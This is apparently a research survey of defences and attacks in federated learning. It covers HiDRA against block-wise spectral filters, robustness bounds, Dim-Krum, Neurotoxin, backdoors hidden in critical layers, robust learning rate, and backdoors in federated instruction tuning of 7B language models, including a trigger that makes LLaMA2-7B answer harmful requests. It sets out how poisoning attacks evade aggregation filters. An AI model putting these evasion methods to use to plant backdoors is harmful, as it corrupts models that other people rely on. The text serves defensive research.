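In tests on CIFAR-10 with very uneven client data, the defense was competitive against attacks that steered the model in a particular direction, including some designed to stay within the pattern of honest updates. It offered little advantage over simpler rules against Min-Max and clients that trained on wrong labels, because these malicious updates had much the same spectral pattern as honest ones.

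### The attack on filters that work in blocks

For a model with a million parameters, the covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the matrix's top eigenvector takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for a model with 10,000 parameters. The time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a million parameters would take almost five years. Earlier implementations therefore cut each update into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filtered each block separately.

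HiDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this shortcut. In each block, the attackers calculate the honest mean and place all their malicious values at a single point in the opposite direction. They put this point as far out as they can without pushing the variance above the threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The total error across the d/1,000 blocks is √(d/1,000) times the error in one block, so it again grows with √d.

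By the earlier calculation, a threshold of nine times the honest variance allows damage of 0.95σ per block, or about 30σ over 1,000 blocks, which is still well below the median's 140σ. In theory, then, filtering in blocks lets the damage grow with d but keeps much of the benefit of filtering whole vectors.

The experiments were much less favourable. Choudhary and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and drew all clients' data from the same distribution. Against the block-wise filter, HiDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. It lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five. Attackers who saw only their own clients' updates still reduced accuracy on the three datasets by 86, 65 and 26 points. With 5% of clients malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by more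 than 70 points, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it fell most sharply as the malicious share rose from 10% to 20%.

Part of the damage may come from the defence using the same threshold for every block, based on an upper limit on the variance in any block. In a block where honest updates varied less, the attackers could shift the result by many more of that block's standard deviations.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem is fundamental. They construct inputs for which any rule with an error independent of d would also reveal the top direction of variance with little extra computation. A fast rule would therefore give a fast method for finding that direction, and they know of no such method for large inputs in general.

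This argument is weaker than it sounds for federated learning, because they also cite approximate methods whose running time grows roughly with n²d. The top direction is a combination of the n updates (after subtracting their mean), so the server can find it from an n × n table of their dot products, without the d × d matrix. For 100 clients and the 1.7 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network, filling the table takes about 17 billion multiplications. A desktop computer can do that in seconds, so a setup of this size did not need the blocks.

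Lee and colleagues, who include two of HiDRA's inventors, developed RandEigen, a filter that also works with many clients. It multiplies each update by a random matrix that compresses it while roughly preserving distances. With their settings, a million coordinates become about 1,400. The server finds the direction in which these short vectors vary most, but it removes whole clients. The filter has no fixed threshold that an attacker could target. It stops when the largest variance barely changes between passes or when it has removed too many clients.

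RandEigen's running time grows roughly with n × d. Above 8,000 dimensions, it was more than 300 times as fast as the older filter. It stopped HiDRA and the other attacks in the tests, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses it as its robust aggregation rule and notes that older spectral filters have to work in blocks of 1,000.

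The proof behind RandEigen gives much less assurance than these results. It covers at most one malicious client in twelve and limits the error to

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × the honest updates' standard deviation in their top direction.

The theorem bounds the error by a multiple of the standard deviation among the honest updates in that round. The multiplier is 116 at ε = 1/12 and grows as attackers become fewer, which must be an artefact of the proof. For 44 honest clients and a million independent coordinates, the standard deviation is about 150σ, so the theorem allows an error of roughly 17,500σ. The median's error with the same share of attackers is 114σ. Lee and colleagues also do not rule out attacks that succeed without biasing any single step very much.

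### Guarantees that don't mention d

Other theorems bound the error of dimension-wise rules without any factor of d, which seems to contradict everything above. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a measure of this kind from work by Allouah and colleagues (2023). A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group S of n − f updates,

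‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × average of ‖xᵢ − mean of S‖² over S.

The condition covers every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. A smaller κ means a more robust rule. This is the same ratio that Bareilles and colleagues bounded for Krum and Multi-Krum. The table below shows the values that Allouah and colleagues proved, with examples for 50 clients.

| Rule | Proven κ | 5 malicious | 20 malicious |
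|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | 2 |

This bound, like the one for Multi-Krum, depends on d through the honest updates' total variance, dσ², on the right-hand side. A κ of 0.84 therefore allows an error of up to 0.92σ√d, or about 920σ for a million parameters. Guarantees for spectral filters are relative to the variance in the top direction alone, which is only σ² if coordinates are independent. The two kinds of theorem agree when both are stated in terms of the same variance.

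A simple case shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose that n − f clients send zero and f clients send the same vector v. If the f clients are malicious, the honest updates have no variance, so a robust rule must return zero. But the f clients could also be honest, with f attackers among those that sent zero. The honest average is then v × f/(n − f), but the rule still returns zero. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives f/(n − 2f).

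In this example, the honest updates differ in only one direction, so their total variance equals their variance in the top direction and a spectral filter has no advantage. Its advantage depends on how many directions the honest updates spread over, and a small round limits that number. However large the model, 45 honest updates vary in at most 44 directions, so their total variance is at most 44 times the variance in the top one. If both variances are computed from that round's updates, using the top-direction variance instead of the total can tighten a bound by a factor of at most √44, or about 6.6.

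The constants also qualify the common statement that the trimmed mean is order-optimal, meaning that its κ exceeds the lower limit only by a constant factor. The factor is 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 6.75 for 5 malicious clients in 50 but 18 for 20, and it grows without bound as attackers approach half. (Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum removes this growth.)

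With few attackers, the trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee. For one malicious client among 1,000, its κ is 0.006, compared with about 4 for either median and 6 for Krum. Some gap is expected, because Krum returns a single noisy update even when every client is honest, and a median can differ from the mean whenever honest values are skewed.

The trimmed mean needs a good estimate of f. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule set to tolerate more attackers than are present has a weaker guarantee. If a server with 50 clients prepares for 20 attackers and there are none, no rule can guarantee a κ below 0.67, while preparing for five lowers that limit to 0.11. Underestimating f is worse, because a single untrimmed value can make the error as large as the attacker likes.

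Yin and colleagues' original results from 2018 also leave d out of the headline rates. They assume that each client has b examples from the same distribution. For strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution and a loss that rises steeply enough around it, the final error is of the order of

trimmed mean: ε/√b + 1/√(nb)

coordinate-wise median: ε/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b.

The first term is the attackers' contribution, which shrinks as each client averages over more examples, because this lowers σ. The second is the ordinary error of learning from nb examples. Yin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the order of these two terms. The third term, which is specific to the median, comes from skewed values, and adding clients doesn't reduce it. With 50 clients, 100 examples each and ε = 0.1, the three terms are 0.010, 0.014 and 0.010. With 10,000 examples each, the third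 falls to 0.0001 and no longer matters.

These rates describe how the error changes with the amount of data for a fixed model size. To compare model sizes, Choudhary and colleagues list worst-case errors relative to the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. These errors grow with √(εd) for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, and with √ε for spectral filters.

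### Inside the box but outside the hull

The length of an error doesn't show whether the result is a reasonable compromise between honest clients. Agreement theory, which studies how machines in a distributed system settle on a common value despite faults, has two conditions for this. Box validity requires each coordinate of the result to lie between the smallest and largest honest values for that coordinate. The stronger condition requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.

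The coordinate-wise median satisfies the first condition as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, but it can violate the second even without an attacker. For example, suppose three honest clients send the updates (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but their median is (−1, −1, −1), which points in the opposite direction. Each client's update increases the sum of the three parameters by 1, while the median lowers it by 3. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives the same result because only the middle value of each coordinate remains.

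When every client is honest, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median always return a point in the convex hull of the honest updates. If every honest update makes progress in some direction, so does every point in their hull, but a point elsewhere in their coordinate-wise bounding box may not.

Guaranteeing a result in the honest hull despite attackers is much harder. The standard method takes every possible group of n − f updates, forms the hull of each group and picks a point that lies in all of them. As Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, explain, such a point is certain to exist only if

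f < n/(d + 1)

when there are at least two dimensions. For a model with a million parameters, protection against a single attacker would take more than a million clients.

Algorithms for learning without a central server therefore often guarantee only that the result lies in the honest box. In *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues have each client calculate the medians of all groups of n − f updates and move to the centre of the smallest box containing those medians. They prove that the clients converge to a point in the honest box if fewer than a third are malicious. The 2025 paper on approximate agreement proves a similar result for the geometric median, but its algorithm's result may be 2√d times as far from the honest clients' geometric median as the best achievable result.

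When a model has many parameters, an update can be inside the box and still be far from the honest average. With 45 honest clients and normally distributed values, the box extends about 2.2σ from that average on each side in each dimension. With a million parameters, its corners are therefore about 2,200σ from the average, more than twice as far as a typical honest update.

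## Do backdoors show up better in a few coordinates than in the whole update?

An untargeted attacker has to move the combined update far from the honest average, so the distance between the two is a reasonable measure of the danger. A backdoor can succeed at a much smaller distance, because the model only has to change its answer when the trigger appears.

A backdoor in a text classifier can change very few coordinates. These classifiers store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, for every word in their vocabulary. *Dim-Krum* (Zhang, Su and Sun, 2022) used a classifier with 25,000 words and 300 numbers per word, so embeddings made up 7.5 million of its roughly 8.4 million parameters. In one attack tested in the paper, the malicious client changes only the embedding of a rare word such as "cf", which then serves as the trigger. This changes 300 coordinates, or 0.004% of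 the update.

If the attacker shifts each of those 300 values by 3σ and otherwise sends what an honest client would, the squared distance from the honest average rises from about 8,400,000σ² to 8,402,700σ². Honest clients' squared distances vary by about 4,100σ² by chance, so a server that measures whole updates is unlikely to detect the shift. Within the 300 coordinates, however, the squared distance is ten times its normal value.

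*Fed-FA* (2023), a later paper with the same lead author, argues that backdoor patterns in text are obvious in the training data but usually hidden in the parameters.

### Relative backdoor strength

Zhang, Su and Sun measure how visible a backdoor is in one coordinate by its relative strength,

|Δ|/σ,

where Δ is the expected difference between a backdoored value and a clean one. They assume that clean values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that backdoored values follow the same distribution shifted by Δ. A server that suspects whichever of two values lies further from μ makes a mistake when the clean value is the further one. The probability of this is

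2Φ(Δ/√2σ) × Φ(−Δ/√2σ),

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The product has a simple origin. Take the two values' deviations from μ, and compute their sum and their difference. The server errs exactly when one of these is positive and the other negative. The two are independent, and for a positive Δ each has the unexpected sign with probability Φ(−Δ/√2σ).

The error probability is 0.5 (chance) at strength 0 and falls to about 0.36 at strength 1, 0.14 at strength 2 and 0.03 at strength 3.

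For a set of coordinates, the server adds up the squared deviations, and the theorem gives an upper bound on the error probability:

4 × (sum of σ²(σ² + Δ²)) / (sum of Δ²)².

Coordinates without a backdoor add to the numerator but not to the denominator, so including them raises the bound. For the 300 embedding values shifted by 3σ, the bound is below 0.2%. For all 8.4 million coordinates it is 4.6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The error in that case, calculated directly, is about 32%.

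Zhang, Su and Sun also measured this on real updates. When they used every coordinate, the malicious client in the text tasks had a lower Krum score than the median client, so it looked more normal than a typical honest one. As they restricted the comparison to the coordinates with the largest |Δ|, its score rose above the median. Image backdoors stood out whichever share of the coordinates they used. They conclude that text backdoors are harder to detect, but the image results in this comparison come from one small network trained on MNIST.

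### How Dim-Krum works

Dim-Krum keeps the framework of Multi-Krum and changes how the server measures distance. In each round:

1. For every pair of clients, the server finds the K coordinates in which their updates differ most. K is 0.1% of all coordinates by default, or about 8,400 here.
2. The distance between the two clients is their average absolute difference in those K coordinates.
3. Each client's score is the sum of its distances to its nearest neighbours. With ten clients, the server counts five neighbours.
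4. The server adds 0.9 times the client's score from the previous round, which already contains earlier scores.
5. It takes the client with the lowest score and that client's five nearest neighbours, and averages their complete updates.
6. It adds random noise to every coordinate of the average, except in the last round. The standard deviation of the noise is five times that of the selected clients' values in the coordinate.

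Like momentum, the memory in step 4 exposes clients that are slightly odd in every round, but only if the same clients return. The 5σ noise in step 6 is about twelve times as large as the random error in an average of six honest values, which is about 0.4σ.

Step 1 is also less powerful than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes the set of coordinates is known, but the server has to find them by looking for large differences, many of which arise by chance among millions of coordinates. If honest values are normally distributed, two honest clients differ by about 5σ on average in their 8,400 most different coordinates. Only about one in eight of the embedding values shifted by 3σ would differ enough to be selected.

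With a shift of 10σ, all 300 shifted coordinates would be selected. They would raise the malicious client's distance from an honest one by about 4%, compared with 0.09% for the Euclidean distance over all coordinates. Selecting coordinates therefore magnifies the effect of a strong, concentrated backdoor on the distance about fortyfold, but does little against a weak one.

### Results on text

The main tests used two datasets of film reviews, one of Amazon reviews and one of news articles. Ten clients with similar data trained for 30 rounds, and one of them was malicious. Zhang, Su and Sun repeated each experiment ten times, making a different client malicious each time.

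The experiments used four attacks. EP and BadWord both use a rare word as the trigger, but EP changes only that word's embedding, while BadWord trains the whole model on poisoned texts. BadSent's trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3d movie", and HiddenKiller's is a particular sentence structure. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four datasets.

| Rule | EP | BadWord | BadSent | HiddenKiller | Average |
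|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.40% | 99.17% | 100.0% | 78.83% | 94.35% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 92.28% | 95.98% | 99.98% | 64.17% | 88.10% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.73% | 87.78% | 99.85% | 60.10% | 82.12% |
| CRFL | 46.28% | 60.05% | 86.28% | 52.14% | 61.19% |
| Krum | 11.49% | 64.20% | 97.45% | 41.64% | 53.69% |
| Dim-Krum | 13.22% | 15.29% | 22.16% | 22.90% | 18.39% |

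CRFL combines RFA with random noise and a limit on the length of the model's whole parameter vector. The row for Krum is hard to interpret because the paper groups the original rule, Multi-Krum and Bulyan under that name.

Dim-Krum has by far the lowest average. Some of the remaining 18% isn't due to the backdoor, because a clean model also misclassifies some of the triggered texts. On SST-2, one of the film review datasets, the attack succeeded 32.65% of the time against Dim-Krum, but the model also misclassified about 22% of ordinary reviews. On the news articles, the attack succeeded only 3.19% of the time.

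EP is the most concentrated of the four attacks, so it should favour Dim-Krum most, yet Krum did slightly better against it. This may be because EP changes its few coordinates so much that the whole update is still long. Krum did worst against BadSent, whose trigger consists of common words.

Zhang, Su and Sun then varied the settings of Dim-Krum on BadSent, the attack that the existing rules handled worst:

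| Version of Dim-Krum | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% of coordinates | 19.82% | 84.40% |
| 0.1% of coordinates (default) | 22.16% | 84.62% |
| 1% of coordinates | 48.07% | 84.66% |
| 10% of coordinates | 89.10% | 84.50% |
| All coordinates | 99.91% | 84.27% |
| Default without memory | 52.86% | 84.68% |
| Default without noise | 64.17% | 86.76% |

The first five rows are the best evidence for the method, since only the share of coordinates changes. When all coordinates were used, memory and heavy noise together didn't help. About 84 coordinates out of 8.4 million were enough for a good result. Selection isn't enough on its own either, since the backdoor succeeded nearly three times as often without noise (last row) as in the default version.

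The noise probably also explains most of the loss in accuracy. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, clean accuracy was 84.59% with Dim-Krum and 86.66% with plain averaging. On one of the film review datasets, the gap was four points.

### Where Dim-Krum fails

With uneven client data, the average success rate rose to 57.25%, compared with 69.61% for Krum. Accuracy fell to 78.29%, seven points below plain averaging. Updates from honest clients with different kinds of text also differ widely, so the backdoor's coordinates no longer rank among the most different.

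More attackers also weakened the defence. The backdoor's success rate under Dim-Krum was 24.37% with two malicious clients among the ten, 35.74% with three and 53.68% with four. With four, the rate under Krum was 96.28%, so Dim-Krum was still the better defence, but the backdoor worked more than half the time.

Even with a single attacker, the attack success rate varies widely around its average, because it is low when Dim-Krum identifies the malicious client and high when it doesn't. The standard deviation between runs with different malicious clients was 10 to 20 percentage points.

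Zhang, Su and Sun tried several attacks designed to evade Dim-Krum. In one, the malicious client did not change the trigger word's embedding. In others, it penalised the distance from a clean update or kept |Δ|/σ below a small limit in every coordinate. Success rates stayed between 13% and 18%. They suggest that a strong backdoor is easy to detect, while the noise overwhelms a weak one. This is plausible, but they tested only attacks with a trigger word, which were the easier ones for Dim-Krum.

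*Fed-FA* tries to estimate how much the clients' data differ, instead of measuring distances between parameters. It reports better results than all the parameter-distance methods in its comparison.

### Why didn't the median help?

The coordinate-wise median and Dim-Krum both work on single coordinates, but the backdoor still succeeded 82% of the time against the median. The median discards extreme values in each coordinate without tracking which clients sent them. Dim-Krum adds up a client's differences over thousands of coordinates and, if the total is too high, drops the client's whole update, including the parts that look normal.

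A backdoor can also get through with small shifts instead of extreme values, as in *A Little Is Enough*. One attacker among ten clients can move the median by 0.14σ per round, which adds up to about 4σ over 30 rounds.

The comparison with Dim-Krum is not entirely fair, because the median was tested without noise or memory. Adding noise and a length limit to RFA, as CRFL does, lowered the average success rate from 88% to 61%. A median with the same noise as Dim-Krum might have brought the rate well below 82%. Only the comparison between different shares of coordinates holds everything else constant, and it supports using a few coordinates as evidence against a client, but not filtering the values themselves.

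### Attackers who choose their coordinates

An attacker can also choose which parameters hold the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses this choice to make backdoors last longer. Honest clients' updates usually erase a backdoor within a few rounds after the attacker stops taking part, because they keep changing the parameters the backdoor depends on.

In Neurotoxin, the attacker finds the coordinates that changed most in the previous round's combined update, typically the top 1% or so. It then trains on poisoned data but sets its changes in those coordinates to zero. Most of the length of an honest update is in a small number of coordinates, so avoiding these keeps the backdoor out of the parameters that honest clients are about to overwrite.

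In a test of next-word prediction on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor after 67. With a single common word as the trigger, this took 32 and 122 rounds. The server limited the length of updates in all these tests, but this didn't prevent the attack.

Neurotoxin's choice of coordinates ought to make the backdoor easier to find. Honest clients hardly change these parameters, so σ is small there and the relative strength |Δ|/σ is high. A test that divided each difference by σ could exploit this, but Dim-Krum ranks coordinates by the raw difference because an estimate of σ from so few clients is unstable and attackers can influence it. Dim-Krum also adds noise in proportion to the spread of the selected clients' values, so if those clients are all honest, it adds very little to the coordinates Neurotoxin uses.

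Equal noise in every coordinate hurts Neurotoxin more than an ordinary backdoor. It shortened the life of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary one from 17 to 13. Zhang, Panda and colleagues also tested a defence that changes only the coordinates with the largest combined values, which are the ones Neurotoxin avoids. The defence weakened the attack but didn't stop it, perhaps because the largest coordinates vary from round to round.

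These figures need some caution. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, found that Neurotoxin used the same dataset to poison the model and to test the backdoor, which can make a backdoor look more reliable than it is on new inputs. They also report that most attacks add the trigger after the image has been preprocessed, although a real attacker can only alter the original image. One attack became significantly weaker when they corrected an error in its code.

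### Hiding in a few layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, confine the backdoor to whole layers of the network. To find these layers, the attacker first trains a clean copy of the model and then trains it further on poisoned data. The attacker replaces one layer at a time in the poisoned model with its clean version and records how far the backdoor's success rate drops. The attacker then copies poisoned layers into the clean model, starting with the one whose replacement caused the largest drop, until the backdoor works there too. In a five-layer image classifier, the weights of a single layer carried the backdoor.

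The malicious client sends poisoned values only for these critical layers and the average of the colluding clients' clean models for the rest. As in the spike attack on Krum, the average brings the malicious update closer to the honest ones, so the poisoned part can deviate more. The colluders also simulate the server's filter on their own clean models and remove a layer from the poisoned set if the filter would reject the update.

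In the tests on CIFAR-10 with uneven client data, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious and the server selected 10 clients per round. The network was either VGG19 or ResNet18.

| Under Multi-Krum | VGG19 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates accepted, ordinary backdoor | 10% | 3% |
| Malicious updates accepted, critical layers only | 91% | 93% |
| Honest updates accepted, critical layers only | 34% | 34% |
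| Average backdoor success, ordinary backdoor | 8% | 4% |
| Average backdoor success, critical layers only | 76% | 90% |

Multi-Krum was thus much more likely to select a malicious update than an honest one. FLAME, which clusters whole updates and discards those outside the main cluster, accepted 93% of the malicious updates for both networks.

The choice of layers affects the backdoor's success more than its ability to evade the filter. When Zhuang and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen non-critical layers instead of the same number of critical ones, FLAME still accepted 98.5% of the malicious updates. But the backdoor succeeded only 3% of the time on VGG19 and 46% on ResNet18, compared with 84% and 90% for the critical layers.

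Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, refined the attack. After copying the poisoned layers into the clean model, their attacker trains those layers a little more while keeping the others fixed, so that the two sets fit together. The backdoor succeeded 97% of the time under FLAME on ResNet18 and 88% under Multi-Krum on VGG19. In the second case, they measured a 57% success rate for the older attack, well below the 76% that its inventors had found in a very similar setup, so part of the improvement may come from differences in how the two groups ran it.

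Both papers show how badly a defence can perform when it relies on a single distance over the whole update, and Foroughi and colleagues call for defences that examine layers separately. But when Zhuang and colleagues tested their attack against defences that adapt to individual layers, the backdoor still succeeded at least 52% of the time.

An attacker can also evade such tests with a backdoor that requires fewer changes to the model. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *FTA* that a fixed trigger requires the network to learn a new connection from the trigger to the attacker's answer, which leaves conspicuous changes in the last layers. Their attacker instead trains a generator that alters each image almost invisibly, so that the network detects features of the target class in it. The backdoor can then reuse existing connections. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in tests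 with eight defences. In terms of relative strength, it lowers |Δ| in the coordinates that a selective filter would examine.

### Reversing steps that clients disagree on

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) proposes a defence, robust learning rate, that works on single coordinates without discarding values or clients. For each parameter, the server counts how many client updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the counts differ by at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average update. Otherwise it applies the average with the opposite sign.

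Their CIFAR-10 test used 40 clients, 4 of them malicious, and set θ to 8, so the server followed the average only where at least 24 clients agreed on a direction. If the 36 honest clients split evenly over a parameter that only the backdoor needs, the attackers' votes make it 22 to 18. That is short of 24, so the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average. Where honest clients largely agree, the attackers' four votes make no difference.

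On Fashion-MNIST, with 10% of clients malicious and all clients' data from the same distribution, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median and sign voting. Under the robust learning rate defence, it never succeeded, and accuracy was 92.9% instead of 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% for an unattacked model, and accuracy fell by about two points.

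So the signs in a coordinate contain useful evidence about a backdoor that the median and majority voting don't use. Both accept a narrow majority, whereas robust learning rate treats it as a possible sign of a backdoor.

The defence slows training. If 40 honest clients are each equally likely to push a parameter up or down, their votes fall short of the threshold about 73% of the time. Even with a true gradient of 0.1σ, for which 54% of clients get the sign right, the server would reverse the step in about two thirds of rounds. Those steps are usually small, because the clients' values largely cancel. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest training normally at first and turning the defence on when the model has nearly converged. Doing so also removed backdoors already in the model.

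θ is also hard to choose. It has to exceed the number of malicious clients, and Ozdayi and colleagues chose it by trying different values and weighing protection against lost accuracy. A real server can measure accuracy, but it can't measure protection because it doesn't know the trigger.

The good results didn't carry over to larger networks. When Zhuang and colleagues tested the defence with uneven data, even an ordinary backdoor succeeded 74% of the time on VGG19 and 61% on ResNet18. On a small network, the ordinary backdoor succeeded only 15% of the time. But when the attackers reversed the signs of their values in the critical layers before sending them, the server reversed them back, and the backdoor succeeded 66% of the time. Ozdayi and colleagues had argued that an attacker can't defeat the defence simply by negating the attack's objective. The layer-based attack does better because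 it negates only the parameters that the server is likely to reverse.

### Large language models

Comparing whole updates works better in recent tests on large language models than the earlier text results would suggest. Clients in these tests fine-tune the model with LoRA, which *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes as the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, and send only the small added matrices. For LLaMA2-7B, this can reduce an update from 6.7 billion coordinates to 16.8 million, about twice as many as in the text classifier used to test Dim-Krum.

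Having fewer coordinates also restricts the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found it noticeably harder to plant a backdoor in LLaMA-3.1-8B with smaller LoRA matrices than with larger ones or with full fine-tuning. However, the attacker in that study was the server, so the attack did not have to get past a filter.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which all clients are honest but unknowingly train on poisoned texts published by an outsider. In tests with ten clients and two 7-billion-parameter models, the backdoor succeeded at least 92% of the time when 10% of every client's training data was poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% was poisoned.

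They then poisoned the data of only some clients and tested three defences. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for poisoned updates by analysing their frequency components, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates and then applies a robust rule such as the median, failed to do so, and the backdoor grew stronger with each additional affected client. All three defences failed once most clients were affected.

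Krum worked here, although it failed 97% of the time against BadSent. But this attack was weaker. With one affected client in ten, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, and it took four affected clients to push the success rate above 60%. The median-based defence did poorly in both studies.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested deliberate attackers, up to four among ten clients, on three models of about 7 billion parameters. The attackers enlarged their updates by a factor of 1.2. In one test, the trigger made the model write negatively about a topic:

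| Defence | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.7% | 51.5% | 31.8% |
| FLAME | 77.0% | 48.2% | 22.1% |
| FreqFed | 66.0% | 50.1% | 25.3% |
| FedGraph | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |

FreqFed was almost useless here, although it had worked well for Zhao and colleagues. Unlike in their tests, the attackers enlarged their updates, the clients' data were uneven and the LoRA matrices were larger. It's unclear which of these differences mattered.

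FedGraph compares complete updates, but it looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Malicious clients all work towards the same backdoor, so their updates resemble each other more than those of honest clients, which are fairly diverse because the clients' data differ. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates, which depends only on direction, exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three measures of its position in the resulting network, clusters the clients on these measures and excludes the outliers. On average, FedGraph classified 95.5% of clients correctly and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones.

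Attack success exceeded 10% in some tests, although the abstract reports that it was consistently lower. For example, it was 21% in one attack that made LLaMA2-7B answer harmful requests. It also remained at 29 to 50% in the tests where the trigger was supposed to cause a wrong classification, but the models gave the attacker's answer about as often without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to be gone.

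Looking for agreement between attackers is an old approach that hasn't always worked. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. In the Fashion-MNIST tests by Ozdayi and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded every time against FoolsGold, because honest clients with similar data also sent similar updates. The approach also requires at least two malicious clients, so it doesn't help against a single malicious hospital in a federation of ten. Dim-Krum, by contrast, did best against one attacker and steadily worse as more joined.

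Chen, Xu and colleagues argue against inspecting only part of an update, saying that the layers of a language model depend on one another and a partial view may cause false alarms. But Dim-Krum worked better with a handful of coordinates than with all of them. Those results came from a small classifier, however, and FedGraph was compared only with FLAME and FreqFed, so it is unknown how well Dim-Krum would work on LoRA updates.

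## Can one defence test both coordinates and whole vectors?

A server can use both kinds of test, judging whole updates first and then filtering the values in those that remain. Bulyan, the defence that *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* proposed along with the single-coordinate attack, works this way:

1. The server runs Krum on all n updates, moves the winner to a selected set and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
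2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 clients, or seven for one attacker and eleven for two. Ten hospitals could therefore protect themselves against one malicious member but not two. With the minimum number of clients, the server selects 2f + 3 updates, so honest clients supply most of the values in every coordinate even if Krum selects all f malicious updates.

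This majority stops the spike. Suppose two more honest clients join the five in the earlier example, where the malicious client sends (1, 1, 9). Krum selects five of the seven updates. If the malicious update is among them, as it would be in a model with enough parameters, the third coordinate contains one 9 and four values near 1, so the three values nearest the median don't include the 9. The majority also protects against bad values scattered across all updates, which defeat Krum when it is used alone. As long as no coordinate contains more than f bad values, most of the selected values in each coordinate are good, whichever updates Krum selects.

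The paper proves that each coordinate of the result differs from any honest client's value by on the order of σ/√d on average, where σ bounds the spread of the whole gradient. If all coordinates vary equally, σ/√d is the standard deviation of one coordinate, so the bound doesn't shrink as models grow. A coordinate can therefore be off by about as much as an honest client's value typically is, whereas with Krum it can be off by √d times as much. The error over all coordinates together can still grow with √d, as it does for the median.

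The proof includes the false claim that every value the server keeps lies between two honest ones. With nine clients and f = 1, for example, the selected values might be −10, −9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and a malicious 1. The server drops the two values furthest from the median, −10 and −9, and keeps the 1, even if no honest client sent anything above 0. The bound still holds because a malicious value that the server keeps is never further from the median than the honest values the server drops. But unlike the coordinate-wise median, Bulyan doesn't guarantee a result within the honest range.

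The tests used 30 honest and 9 malicious clients, the minimum total Bulyan requires for f = 9. The single-coordinate attack had no effect on Bulyan on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. On MNIST, at the learning rate of 1 where Krum failed, Bulyan was as accurate as averaging the honest gradients alone.

With these settings, Bulyan averages only three of the 39 values in each coordinate, so its output is noisier than the mean. In tests without attackers, this noise slowed training when batches were very small, but the slowdown became slight at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

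El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, reduce this noise with multi-Bulyan. Each time the server runs Krum, it also records the Multi-Krum average of the best-scoring updates. It still takes the medians from Krum's winners, but then combines the recorded averages nearest to each median instead of single clients' values. They prove that without attackers, multi-Bulyan learns about (n − 2f)/n times as fast as plain averaging, counted in training steps. That is 54% for 39 clients and f = 9, while Krum can fall to 1/n of averaging's speed. Multi-Bulyan also selects two fewer updates than the original Bulyan, so the last run of Krum has the 2f + 3 updates its guarantee requires instead of only 2f + 1.

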